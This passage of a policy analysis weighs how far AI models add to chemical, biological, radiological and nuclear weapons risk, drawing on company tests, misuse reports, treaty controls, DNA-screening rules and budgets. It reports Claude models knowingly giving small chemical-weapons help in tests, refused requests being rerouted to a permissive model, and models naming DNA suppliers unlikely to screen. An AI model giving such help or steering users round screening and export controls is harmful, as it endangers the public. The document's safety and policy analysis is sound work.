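Amazon's planning trial included a control group and assessed chemistry separately. The model's help with chemical plans stayed below the company's threshold, but it may still have provided some uplift.

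Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. The models therefore did not always refuse, but the tests don't show that their help was more useful than a web search.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI tested o1, a model it released in December 2024, for nuclear and radiological risk. It recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government, trained them on its risk levels and gave them a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They held 42 conversations with it about steps in making a weapon. OpenAI reports that 32 were rated low risk and 10 medium. Under the company's policy at the time, a medium rating meant that the model gave experts meaningfully better help. Four conversations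 were initially rated high, but additional reviewers lowered all four ratings.

As far as OpenAI could tell from unclassified information, the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. The exercise had no control group, and OpenAI says a full evaluation would require help from the US Department of Energy. The result is reasonable evidence that o1 was not dangerous in the hands of someone without access to classified information, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable models released nearly two years later.

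Governments may have better evidence. Anthropic has given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to models before release. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions its nuclear work with the Department of Energy but gives no measure of uplift.

Secrecy is hard to avoid when testing whether AI helps people design nuclear weapons. To grade a model's answer about weapon design, someone has to know the correct answer, which may be classified. A published report that a model had solved a design problem could confirm the solution to anyone who can ask it the same question. Even a list of the questions would show which problems matter. Governments could publish a broad conclusion with less risk, such as whether uplift had increased since the previous model, but outsiders would have to take it on trust. Until they do, a planner without clearance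 can't tell whether nuclear uplift is low, or high but kept secret.

OpenAI's exercise combined radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to dirty bombs. Amazon's trial separated the two, and only the radiological result exceeded its threshold. One company's trial of written plans is limited evidence, but it counts against dropping radiological weapons from a policy on the grounds that AI adds little to them. It is also a good reason to repeat the test on other companies' models.

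### What people have tried to do with Claude

Records of misuse show what real users ask AI for, which trials cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. These include biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse.

The report describes five biological cases. Three involved research on viruses, including an attempt to get help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity, and weeks of planning for work on bird flu in mammals. The other two involved venoms and toxins. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from their countries, and several had links to state programmes. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and the same research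 could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

These cases are weak evidence of which weapons people seek help with. Anthropic selected them as notable examples, and a company finds more misuse where it looks harder. Anthropic has invested heavily in classifiers for biology, so a lack of published chemical cases may reflect what it monitors and chooses to report. The cases are also poor evidence of uplift. In the bird flu case, the classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help.

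The report is more useful on who the users are. All five cases involved trained researchers, which supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies concentrate too much on lone terrorists. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The toxin research went largely unblocked because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds.

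One case also shows that attackers can switch between models. A platform that resold access to Claude took the requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's safeguard worked on Claude, but it affected the research less than the number of blocked requests would suggest.

### Novices and states

AI helps a state programme in different ways than it helps a novice, because the programme has laboratories, money and trained staff. Biology tests suggest that trained people gain more. Experts working with Mythos Preview consistently produced largely feasible attack scenarios. Ten PhD biologists without weapons expertise, given up to 16 hours each, produced no plan that graders judged both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", and later judged that Mythos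 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic paired five PhD biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with AI experts and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A state with competent biologists but no leading specialist in some field could benefit in the same way.

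AI probably helps novices least with nuclear weapons, because advice doesn't provide the fissile material. That argument is much weaker for a state that already has a nuclear industry. Its remaining problems may be in engineering, computer modelling and buying restricted equipment, and AI could plausibly help with all of them. Anthropic found one user who had Claude run much of the purchasing for Russian government and defence customers, using routes through other countries to evade European trade controls. Those goods were for conventional military use, but a nuclear programme also has to buy restricted equipment.

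A planner mainly worried about states has more reason to test nuclear uplift than one worried about lone attackers, but may have less reason to test chemical uplift. Many states could make the older types of chemical weapon without AI, so the help that matters to an amateur may add little for a state. AI might still help a state develop new agents. Neither the o1 exercise nor Amazon's trial measured help to a state programme.

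Where evidence is missing, the calculation should use a wide range of uplift estimates. If an untested risk were counted as zero, it would get no budget and nobody would test it. The table below lists the uplift estimate separately from the strength of the evidence, so readers can see which low estimates rest on little testing.

| Weapon type | Estimated uplift for novices | Estimated uplift for experts and states | Strength of evidence |
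|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | About 1.4 times per laboratory task (interval 0.74 to 2.62); about 2.5 times the score on written plans | Median expert rating of 2 out of 4; significant for well-resourced groups, in Anthropic's judgement | Moderate: one randomised laboratory trial using 2025 models, several small planning trials, and forecasts that differ widely |
| Chemical | Below Amazon's threshold on written plans | Anywhere from none to the level of a knowledgeable specialist | Weak: one planning trial and a few experts who disagree |
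| Radiological | Above Amazon's threshold on written plans, before the company changed its model | No separate estimate | Weak: one company's planning trial |
| Nuclear | Below Amazon's threshold on written plans | Low to medium for o1, without classified information; no estimate for state programmes | Weak: an exercise on a 2024 model and one planning trial, with the most relevant knowledge classified |

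## How existing controls change the value of AI safeguards

Trials of AI uplift leave out much of what a real attacker needs. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) list the requirements for a chemical weapon as baseline scientific knowledge, critical materials, a laboratory and a means of delivery. Guards, licensing offices and suppliers can stop an attacker who has the knowledge but lacks the rest. The danger added by a helpful AI model therefore depends on how reliably they do so.

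### An attack as a chain of steps

An attack fails if any one of its steps fails. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore

p(knowledge) × p(materials) × p(production) × p(delivery)

where each p is the chance of completing that step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The next table applies this to two imaginary weapons. All the figures are invented, and the weapons differ only in how hard the materials are to get.

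| Step | Guarded material | Easily obtained material |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, without AI | 10% | 10% |
| Knowledge, with AI | 50% | 50% |
| Materials | 0.1% | 50% |
| Production | 20% | 20% |
| Delivery | 50% | 50% |
| Success without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 500 in 100,000 |
| Success with AI | 5 in 100,000 | 2,500 in 100,000 |
| Added by AI | 4 in 100,000 | 2,000 in 100,000 |

AI multiplies the chance of success by five in both columns, so a trial that measured only knowledge would score the two weapons the same. But AI adds 500 times as much risk per attempt when the material is easy to get as when it is guarded. The best way to divide a budget depends on the added risk, not the multiple. Other things being equal, the weapon with guarded material deserves equal effort only if an attack with it would kill 500 times as many people, or if people attempt it 500 times as often.

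AI can also be of little help to attackers where no control is strong. If 80% of would-be attackers already know enough, even perfect advice raises the chance of success by only a quarter.

The percentages don't show whether an attacker who fails can try again. Someone with a 10% chance of making a procedure work has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone who fails to steal uranium will probably go to prison and be unable to try again. A control that alerts the police is therefore worth more than one that stops the same share of attackers but leaves them free.

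### Fissile material and secret designs

Fissile material, which nuclear weapons require, is the clearest example of a guarded material. Governments protect their stocks against theft, and IAEA inspectors check the declared stocks of states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that those states can't easily divert any. Export licences cover the specialised equipment for making more. While these barriers hold, a model that explained bomb design perfectly would add little to the risk from a terrorist group. That supports OpenAI's reasoning for not setting a threshold for nuclear capabilities.

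OpenAI also relies on secrecy, which may not last as well as physical security. Guards keep uranium hard to get however capable AI becomes, but a sufficiently capable model might work out some classified design knowledge from open physics. A small group with that knowledge would still lack the material, unlike a state that makes its own. If help from AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 5% for an actor certain to have the material, it adds 1,000 times as much risk as the same help would for an actor with a 0.1% chance of getting it.

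Controls on states depend heavily on politics. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that military action and new defence pacts are taking precedence over diplomacy, and that some governments are reconsidering whether to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI safeguard can't change that decision, though it might slow the work that follows. The argument from strong controls therefore applies well to terrorists but much less well to states with a nuclear industry.

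### Radioactive sources

Dirty bombs don't fit either column of the table well. Hospitals and construction firms need radioactive sources, so governments can't lock them all away as they do weapons-grade uranium. Knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either, since the Council on Foreign Relations rates getting the material as the hardest part. If that is right, both the danger AI adds and the benefit of restricting it are limited. Amazon's radiological result casts some doubt on this, but participants in that trial didn't have to obtain a radioactive source.

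Securing or replacing radioactive sources is probably a better investment than adding safeguards to chatbots. More than half of the thefts in the IAEA's records happened during transport, according to Nuclear News, and chatbot safeguards don't protect sources in transit. Some hospitals can also replace a radioactive source with an X-ray machine, so there is no source to steal.

### Chemical inspections and licences

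Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. Governments also license the export of many precursors. This system has worked well against declared stockpiles. The United States destroyed its last in July 2023, and the OPCW then announced that no official stockpiles remained, as Chaudhry and Klein note.

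The Chemical Weapons Convention is much less suited to stopping a small group. Inspectors visit industrial plants rather than rented rooms, and licensing offices have little reason to suspect a modest purchase of a common chemical. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin before the convention came into force in 1997, so its attacks don't show how well the treaty works, but a similar group could still escape routine inspections.

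Enforcement against states has weakened too. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, both government and opposition forces used chemical weapons repeatedly in the Syrian civil war. The UN Security Council's permanent members have been deadlocked for years, and neither the Council nor the OPCW has promptly identified culprits and held them to account. The OPCW has also found evidence of repeated use of riot control agents in the war in Ukraine. A government that expects a slow investigation and no punishment has less to fear from breaking the treaty.

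Materials for chemical weapons are therefore easier to obtain than those for nuclear weapons, and much of the protection against small groups comes from how hard chemical weapons are to produce and deliver. If AI makes those steps easier, few later controls would catch the attacker. That is a reason to resolve the disagreement among Anthropic's chemistry experts before assuming that existing controls are enough.

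### Biology's missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors to check that its members comply. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001. Members are now discussing a way to review new science and technology under the treaty, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. Such reviews could help governments keep up with AI, but they would not include laboratory inspections.

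Biological material would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. Microbes multiply, so someone could steal a trace that the laboratory may never notice is missing and grow it into a large stock.

Some biological controls depend on who pays for the research. In July 2026, the US government prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that could make a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy can apply to any biological agent with such potential, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists. However, it largely does not cover laboratories that take no federal money.

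DNA screening is one of the few points where someone outside an attacker's group might notice a plot. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, a DNA supplier, describes screening as largely voluntary in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack wants a law requiring screening, which would also impose the same costs on his competitors, but his account of the incentives is convincing.

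### What the law requires of DNA suppliers

The United States has the most developed rules of the three jurisdictions, but they are not yet fully in force. Its 2024 framework told suppliers to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and let them choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, was to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

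On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main changes:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
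- The same suppliers have to check who their customers are, report any order that raises a flag, and store their records for eight years or longer.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Institutions that break it can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for it for up to five years. Reports of flagged orders will also go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a failed order may lead to an investigation instead of the buyer simply trying again.

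The largest gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may screen all their customers, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* article, reports further criticisms from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the rules apply only to new ones and merely encourage manufacturers to buy back the old. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

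Congress could close the largest gap by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls this a rare point of consensus.

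The EU was at an earlier stage. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and the main regulation would bring "new biosecurity safeguards", according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. The regulation was still awaiting formal scrutiny in the European Parliament and the Council in June 2026, so it placed no duty on suppliers. The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position, but only on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing.

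Britain has only guidance for gene synthesis suppliers, published in 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious orders. The newspaper adds that British rules would achieve little unless the other main centres of gene synthesis acted too.

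Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market. Screening could spread faster this way than through diplomacy, but suppliers with no American customers would have no such incentive.

Such exceptions matter out of proportion to their number. If four in five suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who chooses at random meets screening 80% of the time, but a buyer who knows which supplier doesn't screen can avoid it. Getting the last few suppliers to screen may therefore do more to stop an informed attacker than getting the first hundred to do so. The budget calculation assumed that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, but here the opposite may be true.

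### When AI weakens the control

AI can inform attackers about gaps in existing controls. Chaudhry and Klein describe an exercise at MIT in which language models gave students without a technical background the names of DNA companies that were unlikely to screen orders. This made screening easier to avoid, although the models hadn't made the students better at biology.

Controls that work from a list can also be evaded with chemicals that are not on it. A company that used AI to look for drugs once used its software to look for poisons instead, for a Swiss government institute that studies protection against chemical weapons. In less than six hours, the software suggested 40,000 toxic molecules, including known nerve agents and thousands of apparently new compounds. According to Chaudhry and Klein, most of the new compounds and their main precursors were not on any government watch-list.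 The software only predicted toxicity, and an attacker would still have to make and deliver the chemical. Even so, an export officer who checks only a list could approve a dangerous order.

Gammack expects the same problem in DNA screening, because AI can redesign a sequence to keep its dangerous function without resembling a known threat. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church, says AI could also help people evade disease surveillance and make pathogens resistant to medical treatment. Neither source gives a measured rate of evasion, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

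There is better evidence that AI can help people evade export controls. One of Anthropic's users was already evading them with Claude's help to supply Russian defence customers. Chaudhry and Klein suggest that a language model could also help an attacker write misleading messages to manufacturers and hire people who each see only a small part of the project.

AI help with getting past a control would matter most where the control is strongest. In the guarded-material column of the first table, AI's help with knowledge added 4 successes per 100,000 attempts. If AI also raised the chance of obtaining the material from 0.1% to 1%, successes would rise from 5 to 50 per 100,000. That increase of 45 is more than ten times the increase from help with knowledge.

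For nuclear work, strong controls are therefore a reason to spend less on testing whether a model understands weapon design and more on testing whether it can help someone get past the controls. A developer could test whether its model helps to forge an export document, deceive a supplier or break into a nuclear site's computer network. The first two tests need no secret weapon designs, so they avoid much of the problem OpenAI cites as a reason for not setting a nuclear threshold. The results would also be useful for chemical and radiological risk, because attackers using those materials may also have to deceive suppliers.

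If such a test finds a problem, training models to refuse is only a partial solution, because requests for help with shipping or paperwork are usually innocent. The people who run the control also need to be told, so that they could confirm the order directly with the organisation that supposedly placed it instead of relying on documents that AI can fake.

AI may also weaken several controls at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends combining imperfect safeguards that fail independently. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attackers let only 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if the same AI system defeats both for the same people. Before multiplying the failure rates of existing controls, planners should check whether one model could help attackers defeat all of them.

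### Restricting the model or repairing the control

Where a control is weak, a planner can either make AI less helpful to attackers or improve the control. The next table compares these options for the easily obtained material in the first table. Repairing the control cuts an attacker's chance of getting the material from 50% to 10%. The leaky safeguards fail against 40% of attackers, who get the same help from an unprotected model.

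| Measure | Success of attackers who seek AI help | Success of attackers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Perfect safeguards on every model | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Leaky safeguards | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Repaired control | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Repaired control and leaky safeguards | 0.26% | 0.1% |

Repairing the control reduces the risk from attackers who seek AI help as much as perfect AI safeguards would. It also cuts the risk from all other attackers by four-fifths, which no AI safeguard can do. Once the control works, leaky safeguards prevent only a fifth as many successful attacks as before. They still cut the remaining risk by about half, so they may be worth keeping if they are cheap.

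Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, strengthen the case for repairing existing controls. The Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training may be less robust on these models. It also expects safeguards on proprietary models to become obsolete eventually if other developers train equally capable models without them. A DNA supplier's checks work the same way whichever model the customer used. The supplier can also examine a specific sequence and a named customer, while an AI developer often has only a question that any student might ask.

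However, repairing a control helps only against the routes that pass through it. According to 王, Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. A model that refuses to help with any of them covers more routes than DNA screening does, at least for attackers who can't find another model. Because of these other routes, Gronvall regards screening as only one of several necessary measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These reduce deaths after an attack by any route and also help in a natural outbreak.

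The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a new organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The British government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing power and access to their models. The lab could reduce harm from an outbreak, but its initial programme doesn't include making British DNA suppliers screen their orders.

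The best argument for restricting models is that developers can do it quickly. A developer can change its own classifier without waiting for a legislature, whereas the new American screening policy came 15 months after its deadline and will take most of another year to take full effect. If models without safeguards take a year to catch up with the leading ones, a safeguard delays the danger by about a year. The delay reduces the eventual risk only if governments use it to repair the controls.

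## Where the money and staff go now

Governments spend far more on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than on running the treaties against chemical and biological ones. But most published tests of AI misuse are in biology, and very few are on nuclear weapons. Nuclear risk therefore looks neglected to a planner who counts only AI misuse research, but not to one who also counts government spending.

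### What the treaty bodies spend

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) proposed spending €171.4 million on nuclear verification in 2026, about 39% of the agency's operating budget. Most of that pays for safeguards, the checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear and other radioactive material from theft and sabotage, would receive only €7.3 million from the same regular budget. The IAEA wanted another €43.0 million from donors, so about 85% of the programme depended on money from outside the regular budget. Work on material outside regulatory control, the kind most relevant to a dirty bomb, had €1.8 million of regular funding.

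The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) calls the IAEA's nuclear security work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding" and warns that repeated budgets with no increase for inflation amount to real cuts. The IAEA had estimated that prices would rise by 3.8% in 2026, but its member states agreed to keep the budget at the 2025 level, even though the agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. Some members also pay late. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, which is nearly a third of what members owed for 2025 and more than the yearly budget of the chemical weapons treaty body.

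The OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 and a preliminary €82.0 million for 2027. Of the 2026 total, €33.2 million goes to verification and €47.5 million to international cooperation, administration and other costs. The plan allows for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Thirty-two OPCW members are in arrears.

The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has four staff and about $2.1 million a year, while the OPCW's 2025 budget was roughly $94 million, or 45 times as much, according to NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025). *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a short guide to the treaty, gives $2.1 million as the budget of the whole convention instead of the unit alone, but this barely affects the comparison. The unit began in 2006 with three staff and gained its fourth only at the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, according to *A Modular-Incremental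 Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention*.

Donors add to the core budget. According to UNODA, the unit sought support from the Global Partnership, an international initiative against weapons of mass destruction, to help African countries carry out the treaty. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) records a separate project worth C$4.5 million over about three years, for legal help, training and outreach in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. That is about C$1.5 million a year from one donor, a large addition to a core budget of $2.1 million.

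### National budgets

One US budget account is much larger than the budgets of all three treaty bodies combined. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, has $2,367 million for nuclear nonproliferation in the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. That is about 25 times the OPCW's 2025 budget and more than 1,100 times the $2.1 million for the biological treaty. The US administration has asked for 1% more in 2027.

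The NNSA also maintains America's own nuclear weapons, and that spending should not be counted as money for preventing nuclear attacks. Weapons activities make up about 84% of the agency's $32.8 billion request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*.

The nonproliferation account also includes some radiological work. According to the Department of Energy, one of the account's programmes aims to prevent radiological or nuclear incidents and works through 11 national laboratories. The IAEA's security budget also combines nuclear and radiological work. Neither budget therefore gives a separate figure for radiological weapons, where one would be most useful because radioactive sources are much easier to get than fissile material.

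| Weapon type | Budget | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA verification | 2026, proposed | €171.4 million | IAEA |
| Nuclear and radiological | IAEA nuclear security, regular funds | 2026, proposed | €7.3 million | IAEA |
| Nuclear and radiological | IAEA nuclear security, sought from donors | 2026, proposed | €43.0 million | IAEA |
| Nuclear and radiological | US nonproliferation account | 2026, enacted | $2,367 million | Congressional Research Service |
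| Chemical | OPCW, whole budget | 2026, approved | €82.9 million | OPCW |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 2025 | About $2.1 million | NTI |

The table understates spending on biological risk because countries also spend money at home on vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital preparedness, none of which passes through the treaty's support unit. American biodefence spending, for example, rose steeply after the anthrax letters. The treaty is clearly short of money, but that doesn't show that biological risk as a whole is neglected. A fair ranking would need American totals for biological and chemical defence to compare with the nuclear account, and British totals for all four weapon types, but none of the documents in the table contains these.

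### Private grants

Philanthropy is small next to these budgets, but it often pays for independent research and advocacy that governments are reluctant to fund. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of biosecurity. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private donors in nuclear policy, has left the field, though Longview Philanthropy and others still make grants there.

MacArthur's exit would barely change the total spent on nuclear security. An invented figure of $20 million a year for a foundation's grants would be less than 1% of what the NNSA spends on nonproliferation. But that $20 million could pay for 100 researchers at $200,000 each, and their institutes might have no other funder. The NNSA's laboratories can't easily replace them, because their staff are poorly placed to criticise government policy. So nuclear policy research outside government can be neglected even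 while nuclear security in general is well funded.

Comparing grants by weapon type would require separating kinds of work such as disarmament advocacy, materials security and AI research. The available description of AI grants doesn't separate them. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports "millions of dollars in research grants" for work on AI and nuclear war, but not how much each funder gave or when. It lists MacArthur among the funders, so some of that support may already have ended.

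### Counting only work on AI

Even the research those millions fund reveals little about whether AI could help someone get a nuclear weapon. The work described in the AI Frontiers commentary is mainly about how AI would behave if a government let it advise on, or make, the decision to launch. In one study from King's College London, language models in simulated crises chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The commentary argues that the study drew press coverage because it fitted a familiar story about AI and nuclear weapons, and that no leader would hand that decision to AI. It argues for more attention to arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to think. These topics also leave out terrorist groups looking for uranium and states building their first bomb.

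The same thing happens in policy work. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held joint meetings on AI's links with biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military decision-making. The project summary lists no chemical strand, and the nuclear strand dealt with command and control. A planner who counted every grant or workshop labelled "AI and nuclear" would greatly overestimate the attention AI-assisted proliferation gets.

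Biology gets more of the work on misuse itself. Even the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) features just one project, on biosecurity, on its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces AI as a matter for both nuclear security and biosecurity. NTI has also set up a working group with Concordia AI to improve tests of models' biological capabilities, with members from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. This is only weak evidence of priorities, since a web page doesn't show how much NTI spends on each area.

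The OPCW, the treaty body for chemical weapons, has begun to look at AI. In June 2025 it held a four-day workshop in Shanghai with the Chinese government on AI and chemical safety and security, according to CBW Magazine (2025). It also lists an Artificial Intelligence Research Challenge among its featured topics. But its budget decision has no separate line for AI, and a workshop for officials and industry doesn't measure whether an AI model helps an attacker.

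Published tests are the best available measure of effort on misuse. The next table counts those discussed so far that involved human participants or expert reviewers. Amazon's trial covered every weapon type, so it appears in all four rows, and OpenAI's exercise with o1 appears under both radiological and nuclear.

| Weapon type | Tests of AI with people | Other AI-specific work with a known amount |
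|---|---|---|
| Biological | About 10 | £100 million from the British government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Biosecurity Lab |
| Chemical | 3 | None |
| Radiological | 2 | None |
| Nuclear | 2 | "Millions of dollars" for research on AI and nuclear war |

This count is rough. Most of the biology tests come from Anthropic, so another company with a different policy could change the totals. The tests also vary greatly in size. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, while one chemistry test consisted of two specialists reviewing a model. Weighting the tests by the hours people spent on them would put biology even further ahead.

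The lab's £300 million should also be interpreted cautiously, because much of it is not cash and it supports defences against outbreaks, not tests of whether a chatbot helps an attacker. Excluding the lab and the research on nuclear war leaves no funding figures to compare, so the ranking for AI misuse depends entirely on the number of tests.

Staffing would be better evidence because a permanent post shows a continuing commitment, whereas a company can hire a panel of experts for a week. The most useful figures would be the numbers of biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and at each large developer. None of the budgets or test reports above includes them. The number of experts in an individual test is a poor substitute because it depends so much on the test's design.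 Amazon's nearly even split suited a comparison of all four weapon types, while Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview used more than a dozen biology experts and only two chemists.

### How the ranking reverses

Hiring one specialist at $300,000 a year would increase the biological treaty's budget by 14% and the American nonproliferation account by about 0.01%. On those figures, biological risk looks far more neglected than nuclear risk.

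Counting reviewers of AI models gives a different answer, in which biology looks like the best-covered weapon type and the others look neglected. One more specialist would have enlarged Anthropic's biology panel by less than 8% and its chemistry panel by half. At a company with no nuclear specialist, the first one would make up the whole nuclear review effort.

Both calculations are correct. The first is useful to a donor choosing between treaty bodies, and the second to someone deciding which experts should test the next model, because guards and inspectors don't do that work.

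The nuclear figure for AI work could also be badly wrong, because the public budget table has a single line for the NNSA's whole nonproliferation account. An outsider can't tell whether the share spent on studying AI is 1%, 5% or nothing. At 1%, it would be about $24 million a year, which is 11 times the biological treaty's core budget and could easily exceed all private grants for research on AI and proliferation combined.

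### What a small budget doesn't prove

A field may be small because the risk is small. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their nuclear thresholds partly because attackers need material that a model can't supply. If they are right, a small nuclear team is sensible. The few available results, from Amazon and OpenAI, fit this explanation fairly well for people without access to classified information.

That explanation works less well for radiological weapons, where Amazon's model exceeded the threshold, and for chemical weapons, where Anthropic's experts disagreed. Small budgets have left questions about both unanswered. A few more cheap tests would show whether the low spending is justified, and if the results were low, the planner could stop having spent little.

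Secrecy can make a large effort look small. Anthropic works with the Department of Energy on nuclear risk, but the public can't see how many people are involved or what they have found. Publishing the number of staff would reveal much less than publishing the results, and funders could then see whether they were about to pay for work a national laboratory had already done.

If experts are scarce, however, extra money may achieve little even though the field really is neglected. Suppose only 20 people have both the security clearance and the knowledge of AI to test a model on weapon design. A company that offers one of them a higher salary gains a specialist, but a government institute may lose one, and the total amount of work stays the same. Amazon's radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people, which suggests a shortage of this kind. Two grants, one for each field, might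 compete for them. Long-unfilled posts and rising pay would be signs of scarcity, and money would then be better spent on training people or getting them cleared.

These explanations call for different responses, and the budget figures alone aren't enough to tell which ones apply. For chemistry, scarcity and secrecy seem less likely to be the main problem. Amazon found 12 technical experts for its trial, so Anthropic could probably have found more than two or three. Anthropic's low number looks like a choice about priorities that would be inexpensive to change. For nuclear weapons, all three explanations are plausible. The share of government work that deals with AI is the missing figure most likely to change a planner's decision.

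## What is gained and lost by treating CBRN as one category

Treating CBRN as one category in AI policy can hide the neglect of one type of weapon, much as nuclear budgets hide how much is spent on dirty bombs. But the single category also has practical advantages.

### The case for one category

Treating CBRN as one category keeps the legal duty simple. A legislature can require developers to assess whether their models help anyone make or use a CBRN weapon, without rewriting the statute each time the science changes. Separate duties would need four definitions, and some weapons would fit more than one. Toxins already count as both chemical and biological weapons under the treaties. With separate rules, a developer's chemists and biologists could each assume the other team was testing for toxins.

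Account monitoring also works better when it covers all four types together. Suppose a company gives an account points for suspicious requests and has a person review it at 10 points. A user who collects 4 points in chemistry, 4 in biology and 3 for questions about radioactive sources never reaches 10 in any one field, but reaches 11 on a shared count. With a shared count, the company could catch someone who switches weapons, or a chemical plotter who is rehearsing for a biological attack, a possibility that worries Hersman and Nelson. However, a shared count also flags more novelists and curious students.

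Similarly, a single reporting line lets an employee report a worrying conversation without first deciding which weapon it concerns, and it gives regulators one contact.

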